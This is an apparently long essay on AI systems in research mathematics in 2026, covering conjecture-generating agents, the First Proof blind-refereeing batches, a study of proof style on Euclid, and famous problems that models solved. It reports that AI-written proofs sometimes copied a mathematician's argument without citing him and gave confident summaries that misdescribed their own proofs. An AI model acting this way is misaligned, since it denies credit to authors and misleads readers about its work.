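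Astra's failed answers contained better mathematics than its score suggests. One typical answer was an exact formula that held for every row. It used a quantity *s*, always 1 or −1, which a little algebra shows is the Euler characteristic minus one. Astra had found the pattern and described it concisely, but had not identified the shapes behind it. Recognising a familiar concept in unlabelled columns of numbers is also a different task from inventing one. Aggarwal and colleagues think the recognition task would be fairly routine for a mathematician who knows some topology, but they give no human score for comparison.

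### Agents that write research problems

Other recent systems use language models to write conjectures for researchers. *MECA* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds each conjecture together with part of its proof. An explorer agent proposes an argument and must list its assumptions, what it proves and what is still missing. One example compares two versions of an optimisation method. The argument proves that both versions take nearly the same step if both steps end in a region where the curvature is known, and the gap is a proof that they do end there. Critic agents check the arguments, and the system accepts a conjecture only if it has substantial support and one to three precisely stated gaps.

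The researchers tested whether MECA could reconstruct the conclusions of selected papers from source material that left the papers out. They also used it to make 100 new problems, which they evaluated through blinded assessment and by having automated provers try to prove or refute them. They report that the problems were well specified, worth researching and hard for current provers. A prover's failure is useful evidence that a problem isn't routine, but little evidence that anyone would want the answer, because a prover can also fail on a long, tedious calculation.

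*Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (2026) addresses that question more directly. Its reviewing agent searches the literature, runs computations and raises objections, then decides whether a conjecture should go ahead, be revised or be dropped. The agent also rates interest from 1 (few people would care) to 3 (the result would significantly advance the area), and separately rates ambition and how far the problem needs new ideas. Separate ratings are sensible because reasoning models readily confuse interest with difficulty. But the interest rating is still a language model's judgement, and models have tended to rate research ideas too generously.

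None of these agents explores freely. Before MECA writes a conjecture, it fixes the central object, the assumptions it may use and the simplifications it must avoid, and no later step can change them. This stops the agents from making the problem trivial, but it also stops them from discovering that a different object was the right one to study. Gangloff finds that current models in general lack this kind of exploration. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey whose senior authors include Terence Tao, lists generating conjectures and concepts among five priorities for future work.

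### Rediscovery and adoption

Rediscovery is a convenient test because concepts such as primes and homology are already known to be worth having. But the designers also know which concept they are looking for, and their choice of starting concepts, operations or data can put it within a few steps, as Lisp did for AM. The best way to check for this is to remove parts of the system, as Aggarwal and colleagues did, and see whether the concept still appears. Language models raise a further problem, because their training data describes almost every concept they could be asked to rediscover.

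Producing a concept that other people then use is harder, and none of the programs in this section has produced one that changed how mathematicians work. Aggarwal and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AI in general. In the November 2026 version of their paper, they call recent research results startling but find no new concept that AI has created autonomously with the clarity and significance of homology or a group.

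The refactorable numbers came closest. Colton conjectured that, up to any given number, there are at least half as many of them as there are primes. In 2002, Joshua Zelinsky proved this for all sufficiently large numbers. So a mathematician took up a question about a concept a program had produced, but Kennedy and Cooper had defined the concept before the program did, and it has remained a minor topic.

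Mathematicians have adopted conjectures and proofs that programs made. They have proved conjectures made by Graffiti, though people had defined the quantities in them. Jiang and colleagues report that the main Metamath library accepted 23 proofs from GPT-f, an early language model for theorem proving. These were shorter proofs of theorems already in the library.

People also have to read a conjecture before they can adopt it. Gangloff points out that agents now produce conjectures and lemmas faster than anyone can read them, so choosing among them has become the bottleneck. Fajtlowicz faced a smaller version of this problem 40 years ago and used the Dalmatian heuristic to keep the list of conjectures short enough for people to work through.

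## Blind refereeing and the style of machine-written proofs

Mathematicians have to read a proof to build on it, and a correct proof can teach them a great deal or almost nothing. Since February 2026, a group of mathematicians has been recording what experts think of AI-written proofs in a project called First Proof. They give AI systems questions that mathematicians have recently answered in their own research but have not yet published. The project has run three batches of ten questions, and expert referees graded the second and third.

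### Ten questions without grades

Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, drew their questions from fields as far apart as symplectic geometry and numerical linear algebra. Each question had come up in one contributor's research, had a proof of roughly five pages or less, and had never appeared online or in a talk. The organisers tried about 20 questions on the models of the time and kept ten. In early February they published the questions with encrypted answers and invited anyone to work on them before the answers came out on 13 February. They set no grading scheme and told readers not to treat the ten questions as a benchmark.

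They also gave the questions to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, and each contributor commented on the best answer. Two contributors got essentially correct answers. Tamara Kolda thought the machine's answer was better than her own, because it needed less computation and contained an insight she had missed. When she searched the literature, she found the main idea in a paper that the model had not cited. The answer to Joe Kileel's question used a different argument from his, and he called it "somewhat fidgety".

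Some of the failures have more to do with taste than with logic. Lauren Williams asked for a process that moves at random among the orderings of a list, with long-run proportions that match a formula built from certain polynomials. The models offered the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method that produces such a process for any proportions by using them to set its steps. This explains nothing about the polynomials, and Williams had ruled it out in her question by requiring a process that does not use them.

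Mohammed Abouzaid asked whether certain surfaces made of flat pieces can always be smoothed. The models correctly smoothed the surface near each corner but made mistakes when they joined the pieces. Abouzaid thought that long calculations with changes of coordinates could repair the mistakes, but that these would become extremely burdensome in any generalisation. His own proof avoids most of the calculation, and experts can easily extend it to other spaces of any dimension. A repaired machine proof would therefore have settled the question but given other mathematicians less to reuse.

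### Srivastava's question

Nikhil Srivastava's question concerns polynomials whose roots are all real numbers. Two such polynomials *p* and *q* of the same degree can be combined into a third, written *p* ⊞ *q*, whose roots are also real. The operation resembles adding two independent random quantities. Each root of a polynomial has a score, which is the sum of 1/(this root − other root) over all the other roots. The quantity Φ is the sum of the squares of the scores, so it is large when roots crowd together. Srivastava asked whether

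1/Φ(*p* ⊞ *q*) ≥ 1/Φ(*p*) + 1/Φ(*q*)

always holds.

For example, if *p* has roots 3 and −3 and *q* has roots 4 and −4, then *p* ⊞ *q* has roots 5 and −5. The scores of *p* are 1/6 and −1/6, so Φ(*p*) = 1/36 + 1/36 = 1/18. Similarly, Φ(*q*) = 1/32 and Φ(*p* ⊞ *q*) = 1/50. Since 50 = 18 + 32, we have 1/Φ(*p* ⊞ *q*) = 1/Φ(*p*) + 1/Φ(*q*). This equality always holds in degree two, and the difficulty starts with higher degrees.

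Stam's inequality is the same claim for sums of independent random quantities. Blachman's proof depends on one idea, that the score of a sum at a given value is the average of the first quantity's scores over all the ways the two quantities could have added up to that value. Averaging tends to shrink squares, and a standard inequality then finishes the proof.

ChatGPT 5.2 Pro tried to copy Blachman's proof, but there is nothing obvious to average over when working with two polynomials. After three pages of standard facts, the model tried to build an average out of random matrices. It made a false claim about how to calculate Φ and then asserted, without details, that the rest would follow. Srivastava wrote that this sequence of steps "did not make sense to me". He also explained that the plan could not succeed because it left out the scores of *p* and *q* and never used the fact that ⊞ keeps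 the roots real, although the inequality fails for polynomials in general.

The average that Blachman's idea needs does exist, and a short human proof finds it by asking how the roots move. In the example, if the root of *p* at 3 increases by a tiny amount *h*, the root of *p* ⊞ *q* at 5 increases by 0.8*h*. If the root at −3 increases by *h*, the root at 5 increases by 0.2*h*. These two rates add up to 1, because shifting all the roots of *p* by *h* shifts all the roots of *p* ⊞ *q* by *h*. Using the rates as weights, the average of *p*'s scores is

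0.8 × 1/6 + 0.2 × (−1/6) = 0.1,

and the score of *p* ⊞ *q* at 5 is 1/10. The same works with *q*, whose rates are 0.9 and 0.1, since 0.9 × 1/8 − 0.1 × 1/8 is also 0.1.

In every degree, each score of *p* ⊞ *q* is an average of the scores of *p*, weighted by how far that root moves when each root of *p* moves. The rest of the proof mixes the formula from *p* and the formula from *q* in proportions *a* and 1 − *a*. A theorem about convexity, which needs the roots to be real, then shows that

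Φ(*p* ⊞ *q*) ≤ *a*²Φ(*p*) + (1 − *a*)²Φ(*q*).

The best choice of *a* gives Srivastava's inequality. In the example, the best *a* is 0.36, which makes the right-hand side 0.0072 + 0.0128 = 0.02, or 1/50.

ChatGPT chose a sensible plan and got stuck where the plan needed a new object. The weights are a small piece of theory building, because anyone who knows them can try the same substitution in other inequalities whose classical proofs average scores. But this was a single failure by a model from the start of the year. On 14 February, OpenAI published attempts at all ten questions by one of its own models. According to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026), expert feedback suggested that at least five of them, including the one on Srivastava's question, had a high chance of being correct. OpenAI had also believed its answer to question 2 was correct, but changed its mind after reading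 the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis. There were no referees to settle how many of the attempts were correct.

### Thirty referees and 39 solutions

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second batch, for which the organisers added referees. They wanted problems that needed a nonstandard insight and had a proof of at most eight pages. The contributors wrote down in advance what was new in their proofs and how long they had taken to find them. The organisers then ran four AI systems themselves, giving each 24 hours and no help.

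One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, and Moonshot, from the University of California, Los Angeles, were harnesses built mainly on the same model. The fourth system, Princeton's Momus, used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and timeouts corrupted some of its runs. ProofCouncil produced nothing for one problem because of errors in OpenAI's service, so there were 39 solutions in total.

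The organisers replaced the systems' names with random animal names such as Ocelot and Badger. In early June, 30 specialists met at Harvard, and two or three of them refereed each solution as they would a journal submission. The editors' verdicts were:

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
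| Moonshot harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

The organisers counted the first two verdicts as passes, so 17 of the 39 solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. Nature reported that no earlier test had combined research-level problems absent from the training data with formal grading by mathematicians.

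A pass means little more than that the mathematics was correct. The organisers told referees not to rate a correct, comprehensible solution below "minor revisions", however bad its exposition or citations. The evidence about novelty and style is in the written comments.

The referees did not know which system had written each solution, but they knew that a machine had written all of them, and the human proofs were not included. Some of their complaints about style may therefore reflect what they expected of a machine. The organisers could test this by including the contributors' proofs under animal names.

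### Where referees found new ideas

ProofCouncil's solution to a problem about a stochastic partial differential equation impressed the referees most. The equation describes a profile that spreads out like heat while random noise disturbs it and an extra push acts wherever its height is exactly zero. Oleg Butkovsky, Jonathan Mattingly and Lorenzo Zambotti asked whether such a system can have more than one long-run statistical equilibrium. They had already proved that it can't, which took them four to five weeks. Mattingly wrote in advance that the push was too irregular for the classical methods, so they had used newer ones.

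ProofCouncil made a classical route work. It first showed that the push has only a small effect, using the stochastic sewing lemma, which estimates a quantity that builds up over time by cutting the time into short pieces and controlling the errors made in joining them. It then used Girsanov's theorem, which compares a random process with and without an extra push, to link the equation at any positive time to a simpler one without the push, whose equilibrium has an explicit formula. From this, a standard argument shows that there is at most one equilibrium. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless. They noted that it established a somewhat stronger intermediate result than the human proof and used the sewing lemma differently, but they thought the system should have explained the importance of its first lemma before proving it.

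ProofCouncil's answer to a problem in probability is harder to classify. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov considered weights that add up to 1, each kept independently with probability *p*, and asked for which *p* the kept weights always have at least a *p* chance of adding up to *p* or more. In their solution, they most valued a connection to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which is almost 40 years old and concerns how many subsets of a list of numbers have a non-negative sum. This connection let them use a known result about the conjecture to prove their inequality for every *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

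ProofCouncil found counterexamples for every *p* between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. It proved the inequality when *p* is 1/*k* for a whole number *k*, and when *p* is 2/*k* and *k* is at least 6. The referees believed the 2/*k* result to be new. The system's main tool was a case of the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture after a trivial rescaling, but it did not make this connection, which the contributors prized.

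Another problem came from Richard Schwartz, who had proved several years earlier that a smooth paper Möbius band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. He asked for a version in a setting where his theorem does not apply directly, and wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own. Three systems solved the problem, all by translating his proof to the new setting.

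ProofCouncil's version followed Schwartz's paper line by line in places. It used his terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and even his labels B, T, D and H, but never cited him. The referees said that a journal would probably have rejected a human submission for this at once. The Moonshot harness cited two older papers on the subject but not Schwartz's. A referee who was evidently Schwartz found this omission "pretty shocking". ProofCouncil did surprise the referees with the second half of its solution, a construction from six triangles.

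Referees flagged missing or wrong citations in more than half of the solutions in the batch. These errors are unfair to the people whose work goes uncredited, and they make novelty harder to judge. A reader who does not know the literature would credit the machine with Schwartz's ideas, so only a specialist can tell whether an argument is original.

On one problem in algebraic combinatorics, the referees could compare correct answers on taste alone. Sylvie Corteel and John Lentfer had asked for a combinatorial interpretation of certain numbers, a description of objects that the numbers count. Three systems found different valid interpretations. The referees liked ProofCouncil's best. They considered it simpler than the human one but more contrived. The interpretation from the Moonshot harness combined a permutation with an unrelated partition, and ChatGPT's included an extra number that seemed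 out of place. All three got "minor revisions", so the table above does not show these differences.

No system made substantial progress on Larry Guth's problem in metric geometry. Guth had said that the main novelty of his proof was a way to distinguish the problem from a similar one that was already solved. ProofCouncil's partial solution contained several of the ideas in his proof, but one referee noted that it lacked the most novel one.

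### The argument and the write-up

Some of the referees' complaints about exposition concern only the write-up, and a good editor could fix them without changing the mathematics. No solution to the topology problem or the Möbius band problem included a picture, though specialists in those subjects would expect one. The Moonshot harness used "admissible" throughout one proof without defining it, and in another it stopped to explain that (*d* − 1) − *b* = *d* − *b* − 1. Momus wrote that something "structurally mandates" an inequality.

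Some write-ups were better received. Referees thought ChatGPT's solution to a problem in computability theory was perhaps slightly better written than a typical human one. They described ProofCouncil's topology proof as the closest to what a mathematician would write, partly because it recognised the space as a sphere, as most topologists would, and so proved more than the question asked.

Referees also repeatedly found that the systems worked out routine steps in great detail and glossed over the hardest ones. In a problem about matroids, an abstract version of linear independence, ChatGPT explained the easy material clearly and at length. At the crucial step it gave one vague paragraph, relied on standard arguments that were not sufficient, and cited important but irrelevant works. On Guth's problem, ChatGPT deduced the answer in a few lines from a theorem it attributed to one of his papers.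 That theorem was essentially the statement it had to prove, and it does not appear in the paper.

When a human author skips a step, readers usually assume the step is easy. In these solutions, the skipped step was often where the proof failed, and the confident tone made the failure harder to see. ChatGPT's answer to the stochastic problem was wrong because it misquoted a theorem, claiming that a result holds for every starting point when it holds only for almost every one. The referees thought a non-expert would struggle to find this error.

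Some correct proofs also did little to explain the ideas behind them. Two systems solved a problem about lattices by Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy, and the referees rated both solutions essentially flawless. One referee said that ChatGPT's proof followed the strategy of the human proof "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". Another wrote that the Moonshot harness tended to "power through things stream of consciousness style", which made its proof routine to check but little help in organising the ideas. ProofCouncil's solution in computability theory included an overview of its strategy. A referee called the overview misleading at best and possibly false, though every technical detail in the proof was correct.

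A system that can prove a theorem but misdescribes its own proof may be missing something that mathematicians normally get from finding a proof, or it may just be bad at writing summaries. One could test this by asking it to apply the same strategy to a neighbouring problem where the misdescription would lead to errors.

Rewriting a proof can make it easier to check. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a language model break a proof into modules, each with its premises, conclusion and reasoning in ordinary language, and then check them one at a time. They tested the method partly on 24 errors that referees had marked in 16 solutions from First Proof's second batch. It caught more of the errors than a model that judged whole proofs, at the same rate of false alarms. A step that a proof glosses over is easier to spot when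 its module must state exactly what it assumes. But the method doesn't identify which module contains the main idea, which is what a reader who wants to learn from the proof most needs to know.

### Separate marks for clarity

In the third batch, in October 2026, the referees gave separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution. Correctness ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5. An answer left blank scored zero, so a system gained by withholding a solution that it expected to be wrong. The problems had proofs of at most 12 pages, and about 30 referees met at Carnegie Mellon University to grade the anonymised solutions. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the five systems and their base models, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives all five results:

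| System | Main models | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Siege, Anthropic's entry, declined to answer five of the problems and got three of the other five right. Declining takes some ability to tell a finished argument from an unfinished one, which many systems in the second batch lacked. MerLean called GPT-6 Astra but got fewer problems right than that model did by itself, so a harness can make results worse. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Every solution from Humanize contained major errors.

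First Proof (2026) reports that each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. But about a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had negative average scores for exposition, even though nine of the ten were correct. The referees judged that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, so at least three of its seven correct solutions did not. ProofCouncil had seven with adequate citations. It uses the same model but spent $1,888 against Astra's $36, and some of the extra work evidently went into citing sources.

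The two graded batches are not strictly comparable, because the problems, the systems and the rubric all changed between them. Still, the organisers think frontier models now cite the literature substantially better than before, though they call exposition "generally weak". The exposition may be weak partly because reinforcement learning usually checks whether an answer is right, not whether it is clear.

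### Measuring style on Euclid

Referees' comments don't show whether machines share a style or merely make similar mistakes. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for a style by having models reprove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. Claude Opus 4.6 went through the whole book three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. For each proposition, the model could use only Euclid's definitions, postulates, common notions (general principles such as "things equal to the same thing are equal to each other") and earlier propositions, and had to list everything it used. The researchers compared these lists with the references in Thomas Heath's English translation.

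Their main measure is the Jaccard similarity of two lists, the number of items on both divided by the number on at least one. It is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. On average, two Opus proofs of the same proposition scored 0.68, while an Opus proof and the human proof scored 0.37. The other two models' proofs were also more like Opus's than like the human ones.

The models relied much more on first principles than the human proofs did. Definitions, postulates and common notions made up about 40% of the references in Opus's proofs, 47% in GPT-6 Astra's and 13% in the human ones. When Opus did cite propositions, it cited earlier ones. Li and colleagues call this style "building from the ground up". In Proposition 5.18, for example, the human proof is by contradiction and uses three earlier propositions about ratios. The machine proof uses none of them and works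 directly from Euclid's definition of proportion.

Much of the gap in similarity, however, comes from how completely each proof lists its references. Heath cites about four per proposition on average and leaves many elementary steps implicit, while Opus was told to list everything and averaged nearly eight. If a machine proof used the same four propositions as the human proof and also named four definitions, the similarity would be only 4/8 = 0.5, though the argument would be the same. The researchers had a language model classify the proofs, and experts checked the errors it flagged and a sample of the rest. About 68% of Opus's proofs followed the human line of argument and differed only in how detailed their citations were. About 27% took a different route, and the remaining 5% had exactly the same references as Heath.

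The proofs that took a different route from the human one are the better evidence of a style. They were more common where the human proof was long, rising from 10% for the shortest human proofs to 69% for the longest. On average, nearly half of the extra references in these proofs were to results that the human proof relied on indirectly, through the propositions it cited. The machine often worked from these earlier results instead of citing the proposition Euclid had already proved from them.

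The study can't show whether this is a machine style or just a departure from Euclid's, because it includes only one human author. Comparing Euclid with Adrien-Marie Legendre, whose 1794 textbook rearranged much of Euclid's geometry, would show how much two human authors differ. The 0.68 also comes from comparing one model with itself. All the models had presumably read the *Elements* many times in training. That makes their frequent departures from it more striking, but it also makes the book an odd test of how they would prove something new.

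Human proofs averaged 314 words, GPT-6 Astra's 375, Opus's 568 and Fable's 702. Astra wrote almost as briefly as Heath but relied on first principles more than any other model, so a short proof can still argue from scratch. Li and colleagues told Astra to prefer established propositions, with negligible effect. Giving it a separate table of the earlier propositions to consult raised the similarity slightly, but first principles still made up 42 to 48% of its references.

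Mathematicians cite established results partly to save effort. Li and colleagues suggest that a model has less need to do this, because it treats everything it is allowed to cite as equally available. If they are right, a good theory is less useful to the models than to people. Euler's concept of degree saves a person from checking thousands of walks, but a solver that can easily do the extra work gains little from inventing or using the concept. The experiment could not test invention, because the models could not add a lemma of their own and use it in later propositions. Repeating it with that option would show whether they invent lemmas that Euclid did not have.

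The study didn't ask anyone to judge the proofs' clarity either. Li and colleagues expect proofs that reach far back to be harder to follow, and cite research on how the distance between a premise and the step that uses it affects the legibility of older computer-generated proofs. But a student who has forgotten Book V might find a proof from the definition easier than one that cites three propositions.

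### What referees could not grade

In June, Abouzaid and colleagues wrote that they had no concrete proposals for experiments to measure whether AI systems can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions and frameworks. They consider producing these at least as important as proving things. In their paper on the first batch, they gave the example of Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which needed Thurston's new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton's new kind of dynamics.

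First Proof's design leaves little room for such work. A mathematician has already chosen each question, stated it precisely and found a short proof, which excludes questions that require a long new theory. Referees can judge whether an argument is new and whether an interpretation is natural, and their comments on the second batch contain many such judgements, but they can't tell in a two-day meeting whether other people will use an idea. They also can't reward a system for deciding that a different question would have been better, because the rules count that as a failure. The Moonshot harness proved a weaker theorem than the one Guth had asked for, and the referees rightly rejected it because it followed from standard facts.

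Sucharit Sarkar's topology problem shows that much of the creative work can be finished before the test begins. He and two colleagues had defined a new kind of space, built from all the ways of pairing up the letters of a word, and he asked whether it is always contractible, meaning that it can be shrunk continuously to a point. Sarkar wrote in advance that the definition was the novel part and that the challenge was to understand it. He and his colleagues had spent a few hours trying to prove one of the properties that contractibility requires, then looked for a counterexample and found one immediately. All four systems also found counterexamples, including Momus, which did not pass any other problem.

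## How the open problems of 2026 were solved

Counterexamples settled Sarkar's question and most of the famous problems that language models had solved by August. The fact that a model solved a problem shows little about which abilities it used, so it helps to look at the idea that settled each problem and where the parts of that idea came from.

### Four famous examples

Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946 he conjectured that a suitable grid is close to the best arrangement, so the maximum number of pairs would grow only slightly faster than *n*. According to The Decoder, he offered $500 for a disproof. In May an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture with arrangements that have at least *n*^(1 + *δ*) unit pairs, for some fixed *δ* above zero.

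In a grid of whole-number points, two points are √65 apart when the squares of their horizontal and vertical differences add up to 65. Since 65 = 1 + 64 = 16 + 49, there are 16 such pairs of differences, counting signs and order. Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes one unit therefore gives every point away from the edge 16 neighbours at distance one. Replacing 65 = 5 × 13 with 5 × 13 × 17 doubles that to 32, but the grid then needs about 17 times as many points. Each further prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 doubles the number of neighbours again but requires the grid to grow by a larger factor, so the gain dwindles as the grid grows.

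The model replaced whole numbers with larger number systems from algebraic number theory, in which one small prime can split into many factors. The number of times each point's neighbours double is proportional to the size of the system, and each doubling multiplies the number of points, *n*, by a fixed factor. If that factor were 1,000, every point would have about *n*^0.1 neighbours, however large *n* became. Number theorists have known since the 1960s that suitable systems exist.

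Nine outside mathematicians verified and shortened the proof. Rafi and Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, thought that a specialist in algebraic number theory who had looked for a counterexample would probably have found one. No such specialist had a reason to try, because most people believed the conjecture and were trying to prove it. The model contributed by looking for a disproof and using tools from a distant field.

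The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about maps given by polynomials, such as the one that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches areas or volumes near each point. In this example it is 1 everywhere, and the polynomial map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* − *y*², *y*) undoes the first. The conjecture was that every polynomial map can be undone by another polynomial map if its determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude found a counterexample.

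Any counterexample must send two different points to the same place, so anyone can check one by multiplying out polynomials and substituting the two points. Rafi and Schneier wrote that the hard part was finding the map among a huge number of possibilities, and that the model seems to have combined learned intuition with extensive computation. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, told Fortune (2026) that understanding something means making it "fit in your brain" so well that you could regenerate the result from the idea. A formula that passes the check doesn't provide that understanding, but it gives mathematicians something definite to explain.

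In August OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems, including the first construction of a non-sofic group. A group is a collection of reversible operations, any two of which combine into a third. It is sofic if rearrangements of a finite set can imitate any finite part of it as closely as one likes. The whole numbers under addition are sofic because rotating a ring of a million beads by *n* places imitates adding *n*, as long as the sums are small. Until then, nobody knew whether every group was sofic.

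Gowers judged from talks he had attended that the question of whether all groups are sofic was one of the most important unsolved problems in group theory. But several papers had already proposed ways to construct a non-sofic group, and he thought few experts, if any, strongly believed that all groups were sofic. The model was therefore working on a problem whose likely answer and some possible routes to it were already in print.

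Another of the ten results concerns Ramsey's theorem with many colours. The question is how many points there can be if every pair is joined by a line in one of *k* colours and no triangle has all its sides in the same colour. One method is to split the points into two halves, colour every line between the halves with one colour, and repeat inside both halves with the next colour. This handles 2^*k* points. A better pattern uses two colours for five points, one for the ring around them and one for the five-pointed star inside it. Repeating this pattern with eight colours handles 5⁴ = 625 points, against 2⁸ = 256 for halving.

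In both constructions *n* grows exponentially with *k*, and OpenAI's model showed that *n* can grow faster than any exponential. Gowers had worked on the problem long ago and knew what a solution required. The lines of each colour form a graph without triangles. If the points of every such graph could be labelled with at most *c* labels so that no line joined two points with the same label, each point would have a list of *k* labels, one for each colour. Two points with the same list would have no line between them in any colour, but every two points are joined by a line. All the lists would therefore be different, and there would be at most *c*^*k* points. So *n* can grow faster than any exponential only if there are triangle-free graphs that need more and more labels. Gowers had concentrated on that direction, which turned out to be right, but he had not necessarily expected to see a solution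 in his lifetime.

### Are models mainly good at counterexamples?

By early August, almost all of the most famous results from language models were examples or counterexamples. Gowers doubted that models are especially good at finding them, partly because it is hard to say what counts as a counterexample.

Defining a counterexample as an object that refutes a general statement is too broad, because a theorem's logical form does not show which object was hard to find. In 1937 Ivan Vinogradov proved that there is a number *N* such that every odd number above *N* is the sum of three primes. This refutes the claim that no *N* has that property, but nobody calls it a counterexample, because all the difficulty lies in finding the three primes. In 1981 Efim Gluskin proved a statement with almost the same logical form: there is a constant *c* such that in every dimension *n*, some two ways of measuring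 length differ by a factor of at least *cn*, even after the best possible change of coordinates. Everyone regards his result as an example, because the work went into finding the two ways of measuring length, which he chose at random.

Whether a result is called a counterexample also depends on what people had expected. The Ramsey result was a counterexample for mathematicians who believed growth was exponential, but Gowers weakly expected the opposite, so for him it was just an example. Anyone who claims that models are good at counterexamples would have to explain why their ability depends on what mathematicians had believed.

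Gowers's own explanation is that wide knowledge and many fast attempts help more with some ways of finding an example than with others. One can try the standard examples in turn, choose an object at random, or build one bit by bit to meet a long list of easy conditions. These methods are common in the literature and need little judgement. A mathematician may also leave the object unspecified and prove things about it to learn which properties it must have, try to prove that no such object exists and study where the proof breaks down, or repeatedly repair a bad guess. These methods require her to judge whether she is getting anywhere, and Gowers suspected that people might keep an advantage there. If he is right, models should also do well on general theorems that can be proved by combining known methods.

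The results since August fit this explanation better than the idea that models have a gift for counterexamples. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis by djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of the results people had obtained over the past decade. These shares are too close, and the counts too small, to show any difference between people and AI.

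The count does not test Gowers's explanation, because a proof found by trying hundreds of familiar ideas counts the same as one found by deep thought. The count also depends on the definition that Gowers found slippery, since the non-sofic group could go in either column.

### Successes from long lists

Announcements of solved problems leave out the failures. A laboratory that tries ten problems and solves them all has a far better system than one that tries 1,000 and solves ten, but both can announce ten solutions. Laboratories also have reason to choose problems whose answers they can check, which favours questions that are already precisely stated. A model might propose a valuable definition that no laboratory announces, because nobody could confirm its value right away.

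One team did report every attempt. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better solutions, on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known result in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have obtained any one of the improvements in a few months. These results give a success rate, though only for problems the team chose.

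*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, an October 2026 study, tested models on conjectures drawn at random rather than hand-picked. It collected 1,924 apparently open conjectures from papers posted since February, picked 200 of those papers at random and took one conjecture from each. GPT-5.6 Sol tried all 200, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro tried the ones Sol did not solve, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried those that still remained.

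| Model | Conjectures tried | Proofs offered | Counterexamples offered | Unresolved | Typical cost of an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 33 | 49 | 118 | $0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 11 | 15 | 92 | $0.41 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 11 | 6 | 75 | $1.71 |

Fresh copies of the models passed 84% of the 125 solutions. Counterexamples were about 60% of the solutions in the first two rounds but 35% in the third, evidently because the easy ones were found early. Proofs become more common on problems that stay open longer, which agrees with the low share of counterexamples among famous problems.

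The researchers also had models sort the counterexamples by originality, partly because of Gowers's list of methods. About 60% of those from the first two rounds were examples that a specialist would routinely try, and the rest were standard modifications of such examples. In the third round, five of the six needed a non-obvious choice. No counterexample earned the highest rating, which was for objects that do not reduce to known ingredients. Some were trivial, such as a graph with a single vertex, which the mathematicians who posed the conjecture had probably meant to exclude. Some mathematicians may also have published conjectures without trying hard to settle them.

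The models introduced no definitions of their own in 47 of the 55 proofs and 53 of the 70 counterexamples. This is weak evidence about theory building, because many good human proofs introduce no definitions either and the study has no human proofs for comparison. Some of the models' proofs also followed quickly from published results. Nine proofs came after somebody else had settled the conjecture in a later preprint, though in three of those the model gave its own argument.

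Random sampling avoids selection, but a typical conjecture in a recent paper is much less important than the Jacobian conjecture. Another way to avoid selection is to name the target in advance. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that until November one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving whichever famous problems happened to be easy for it. People had singled out the Riemann hypothesis long before any machine could attempt it, so its solution can't be a lucky success from a long list of problems.

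OpenAI's October release of hundreds of results is hard to interpret because it is too large for anyone to read quickly. Neal McBurnett downloaded all the formal proofs that came with it and confirmed that they were internally consistent, but he writes in *After the heroes* (2026) that he did not understand any of them. Sorting the results into proofs and counterexamples is feasible, but sorting them by the kind of idea would take specialists in dozens of fields.

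### Proofs of general statements

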